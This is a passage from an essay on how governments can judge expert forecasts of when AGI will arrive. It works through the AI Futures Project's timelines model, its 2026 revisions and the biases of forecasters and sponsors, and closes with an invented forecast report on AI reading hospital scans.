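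Whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2030 probably matters little to a twelve-year training programme, but those three years could be most of the time available to anyone trying to put safeguards in place before it arrives. RAND says in a footnote that the difference has little practical importance, because the important change is that forecast dates have moved much closer. However, it warns in its summary that very early dates would leave much of its recommended preparation unfinished.

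### Checking opinion against trends and models

A sponsor can compare the date a panel forecasts with one from a model that extends measured trends. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, has such a model and updated it several times in 2026. The model's first milestone is the "automated coder", AI so useful for programming that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it.

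Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, also give a simpler version that anyone can work through. It starts from the speed-up that AI gives programmers. A speed-up of 2 means that they work twice as fast as they would without AI. The model assumes that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) keeps doubling at a steady rate. If the speed-up is now *u*, the gain doubles every *d* months and an automated coder corresponds to a speed-up of *A*, the wait in months is

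*d* × log₂((*A* − 1) / (*u* − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates are a speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20. The wait is 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which leads to May 2028. Other figures in the same article give different dates:

| Input changed | Source of the other figure | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | Kokotajlo's medians | May 2028 |
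| Speed-up now is 1.2 | Top of the range in a METR study | May 2029 |
| Speed-up now is 4 | Survey of Anthropic's staff | September 2027 |
| Gain doubles every 3.6 months | Trend in the staff surveys | November 2027 |
| Threshold is 32 | The full model | September 2028 |

The formula is objective, but people choose its inputs. Lifland and colleagues think the METR figure is probably too low, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part in the study, and that Anthropic's employees probably overestimate their speed-up. Kokotajlo chose five months rather than 3.6 partly out of respect for two other researchers' impressions.

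The full model can also work from METR's time horizon or from AI companies' revenue, and each forecaster decides how much weight to give each method. All three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. This agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs for each method.

In August the three forecasters used the same model and still disagreed widely:

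| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These dates assume that companies go as fast as they technically can.

### The November revision

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts sharply earlier. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development much. By this they mean that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Even Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, previously gave it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass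 top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

The biggest reason was a METR report, which estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. From these two figures, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given a speedup that large less than a 4% chance by November.

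METR would not have been surprised by any overall figure from 1.3 to 3. One way to reproduce the 1.7 is to raise 2 to the power of 0.8. Raising the ends of METR's range to the same power gives 1.2 to 2.4, and at the low end AI is helping only modestly.

The forecasters then tried several methods with the new evidence. Simple extrapolations put the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. The forecasters also ran their existing model many times and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. The median of those runs was February 2027. This result is the least convincing, because the model had given that speedup less than a 4% chance. The model may well be wrong, and the few matching runs come from that same model. The forecasters looked for the fault but reached no firm conclusion.

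They were open about the weaknesses of their evidence. They had published quickly and said that the modelling might contain errors, and they thought that employees' reports of their own speed-up might be too optimistic. In April, they had called METR's time horizon flawed but the best single piece of evidence on when AI will automate coding. One reason for these difficulties, according to RAND, is that AI companies keep the most informative data to themselves, such as records of how much of their research AI does.

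Checking opinion against a trend therefore helped less than a sponsor might hope, because the decisive figure in November was itself an expert estimate about one company. The model was still useful because its makers had used it to put a number on what they expected, so everyone could see how badly the news had surprised them.

### Learning or unreliability?

The AI Futures Project has revised its dates in both directions. In late 2025, Kokotajlo moved his AGI forecast from about 2027 to about 2030, according to RAND, which calls such changes a healthy sign. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved his date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, he had moved it to November 2027.

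Users can learn a lot from the reasons for a revision. Kokotajlo and colleagues listed theirs in April, and most were measurements, such as new models' time horizons, but one was Kokotajlo's impression of a new model. He had assumed that an automated coder must be able to complete tasks that take a person three years, and he cut this to one year because the model impressed him. Getting from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, so at his estimate of four months per doubling, this change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months. Other people can't check his judgement, though it may be sound.

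The direction of past revisions also matters. A forecaster who expects to move a date earlier at the next revision should move it now. The forecasters moved their dates earlier three times in 2026, so they may still be reacting too slowly.

A forecaster can also react too much. If people use evidence well, the squared changes in their probability for an event should add up, on average, to *p*(1 − *p*) by the time the question resolves, where *p* is the probability they started with. Someone who starts at 50% should average 0.25. A forecaster who goes from 50% to 80%, 40%, 80% and 40% before the event fails to happen totals 0.73. A total that high on one question may be bad luck, but similar totals on twenty would show a habit of overreacting to news. The test needs many resolved questions, so it can't yet show whether the November revision was right.

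Other forecasters expect a longer wait. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of today's AI methods, said in 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade" and possibly much longer. He argues that language models can't plan or understand the physical world well enough. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said in October 2025 that AGI was a decade away. In spring 2026, LEAP's median expert forecast 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century. All of these forecasts came before METR's estimate, which might have changed some of them. But the estimate is about the pace of research, so it doesn't directly address LeCun's objection that current methods won't lead to human-level AI.

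Some economists accept early dates for the technology but don't expect it to transform the economy until the 2040s or later, because regulators, factories and organisations change slowly. Their view matters more to a health ministry than a forecast of when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive.

The ministry's forecasters can update their forecast every quarter, even though the ministry can't redesign a twelve-year training programme that often. The ministry can publish each new forecast, set the number of training places once a year, and review that number between annual decisions only if a trigger is met.

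### Threats to trust

Sponsors can influence a forecast through their choice of question. A ministry that hopes to cut spending might ask when AI will read chest X-rays, get an early date, and quote it as if it applied to every kind of scan. It can guard against this by giving supporters and opponents of the cut equal places on the group that approves the question, and by publishing the wording before anyone answers.

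Funding can also compromise the measurements that forecasters rely on. OpenAI paid for the development of the FrontierMath test and had access to most of its problems and solutions. According to RAND, the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't learn this until the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. The late disclosure gave people a reason to doubt a score that may have been sound, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI misused its access.

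People who write forecasts may have aims of their own, just as respondents do. The AI Futures Project wants the industry to pause, and an early date supports that case. Its members may want a pause because they expect AI so soon, and they have published where their earlier scenario predicted faster progress than occurred. Users should know about both the group's aim and these errors.

Summaries are often bolder than the reports behind them. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment complained about a blog post on LEAP's fifth wave. The post called superforecasters the "most bullish" group about AI forecasting because their median date for AI beating ForecastBench's human baseline was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. According to the full report, many forecasters also questioned what that would mean, partly because many questions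 suited machines that can process a lot of data and because AI systems had many attempts.

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and ended its complaint with an advertisement for them. The complaint is only partly fair. The blog post did say that the importance of the achievement was "debated", and "bullish" accurately described the dates. But readers could not learn from the post what the debate was about. This omission and LEAP's earlier confusion of vote shares with probabilities suggest that organisers should ask a panellist who disagrees with the median to check a summary before they publish it.

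Headlines leave out even more detail. The headline of *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) says that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". Someone who reads only the headline can't tell whether the experts think the chance is 5% or 60%.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast can help make itself come true. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a steady rate. Chipmakers began to plan around this trend, and Moore later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because any company that didn't keep up with it would fall behind its rivals. Forecasts that AGI will arrive soon may have a similar effect by attracting money and talented people.

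A forecast for radiology could do the same. If ministers announce that software will replace radiologists by 2035, fewer young doctors will choose the specialty. Hospitals will then run short of staff and buy the software sooner. But if the software isn't good enough, the announcement will have caused a shortage that the software can't fill.

A forecast can also prevent the event it predicts. If companies paused after reading the AI Futures Project's November update, no superhuman researcher would appear in 2027, and the forecast would be neither right nor wrong, because it assumed that companies would not slow down. Organisers should state assumptions like this in the same sentence as the date. They should also record afterwards whether the assumption held, so that forecasters can't blame every miss on a policy change.

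### A one-page report

This invented report uses the panel of thirty described earlier. It expires after six months, because even a careful model of AI progress can turn out badly wrong within three months. It opens with the forecast and states the main assumption in the same paragraph, because some readers will stop there.

> **When will AI be able to report most hospital scans without a radiologist's check?**
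>
> Report to the health ministry, 1 February 2027. Thirty panellists answered between 11 and 22 January. **This forecast expires after 31 July 2027.**
>
> **Forecast.** If governments don't restrict medical AI further, the panel sees an 18% chance by the end of 2030, 50% by 2035, 64% by 2039 and 78% by 2045. The remaining 22% is for later or never. The forecast is about what software can do, not whether hospitals will use it.
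>
> **This year's decision.** Doctors who start training in 2027 will become consultants around 2039. The panel puts the chance that software will still need a radiologist's check then at 36%.
>
> **Disagreement.** Panellists' individual 50% dates range from 2029 to 2043, with the middle half between 2032 and 2040. The AI company staff said 2029, because software already does well on chest X-rays and is improving every year. The radiologists said 2043, because rare diseases provide too few images to test on. Neither group persuaded the other. Nine people who declined to join the panel gave a median of 2041.
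>
> **Money and interests.** The ministry proposed the question, paid £40,000 for this work and would save money by cutting training places. A group with equal numbers from the ministry and the radiologists' professional body agreed the wording before anyone answered. Eight panellists would gain financially from an early date. Their median was 2029, and everyone else's was 2037.
>
> **Other evidence.** Extending the trend in published test scores gives 2031, but most of those tests cover only chest X-rays and breast scans.
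>
> **Track record.** The panel has no track record yet. Its first eight short-range forecasts resolve in December 2027.
>
> **What would change the forecast.** Results from a large trial of software on chest scans are due in June 2027, and the panel gives the software a 40% chance of passing. A pass would raise the chance by 2035 from 50% to 65%, and a failure would lower it to 40%. The panel will answer again within six weeks of the result. It will also answer again if a regulator withdraws scan-reading software because of missed cancers, or if someone releases a large collection of rare-disease images. None of these events would by itself change the number of training places.
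>
> **Use of AI.** A language model sorted the panellists' written reasons. Two people checked its summary against the originals, and a radiologist who disagrees with the median approved this page.
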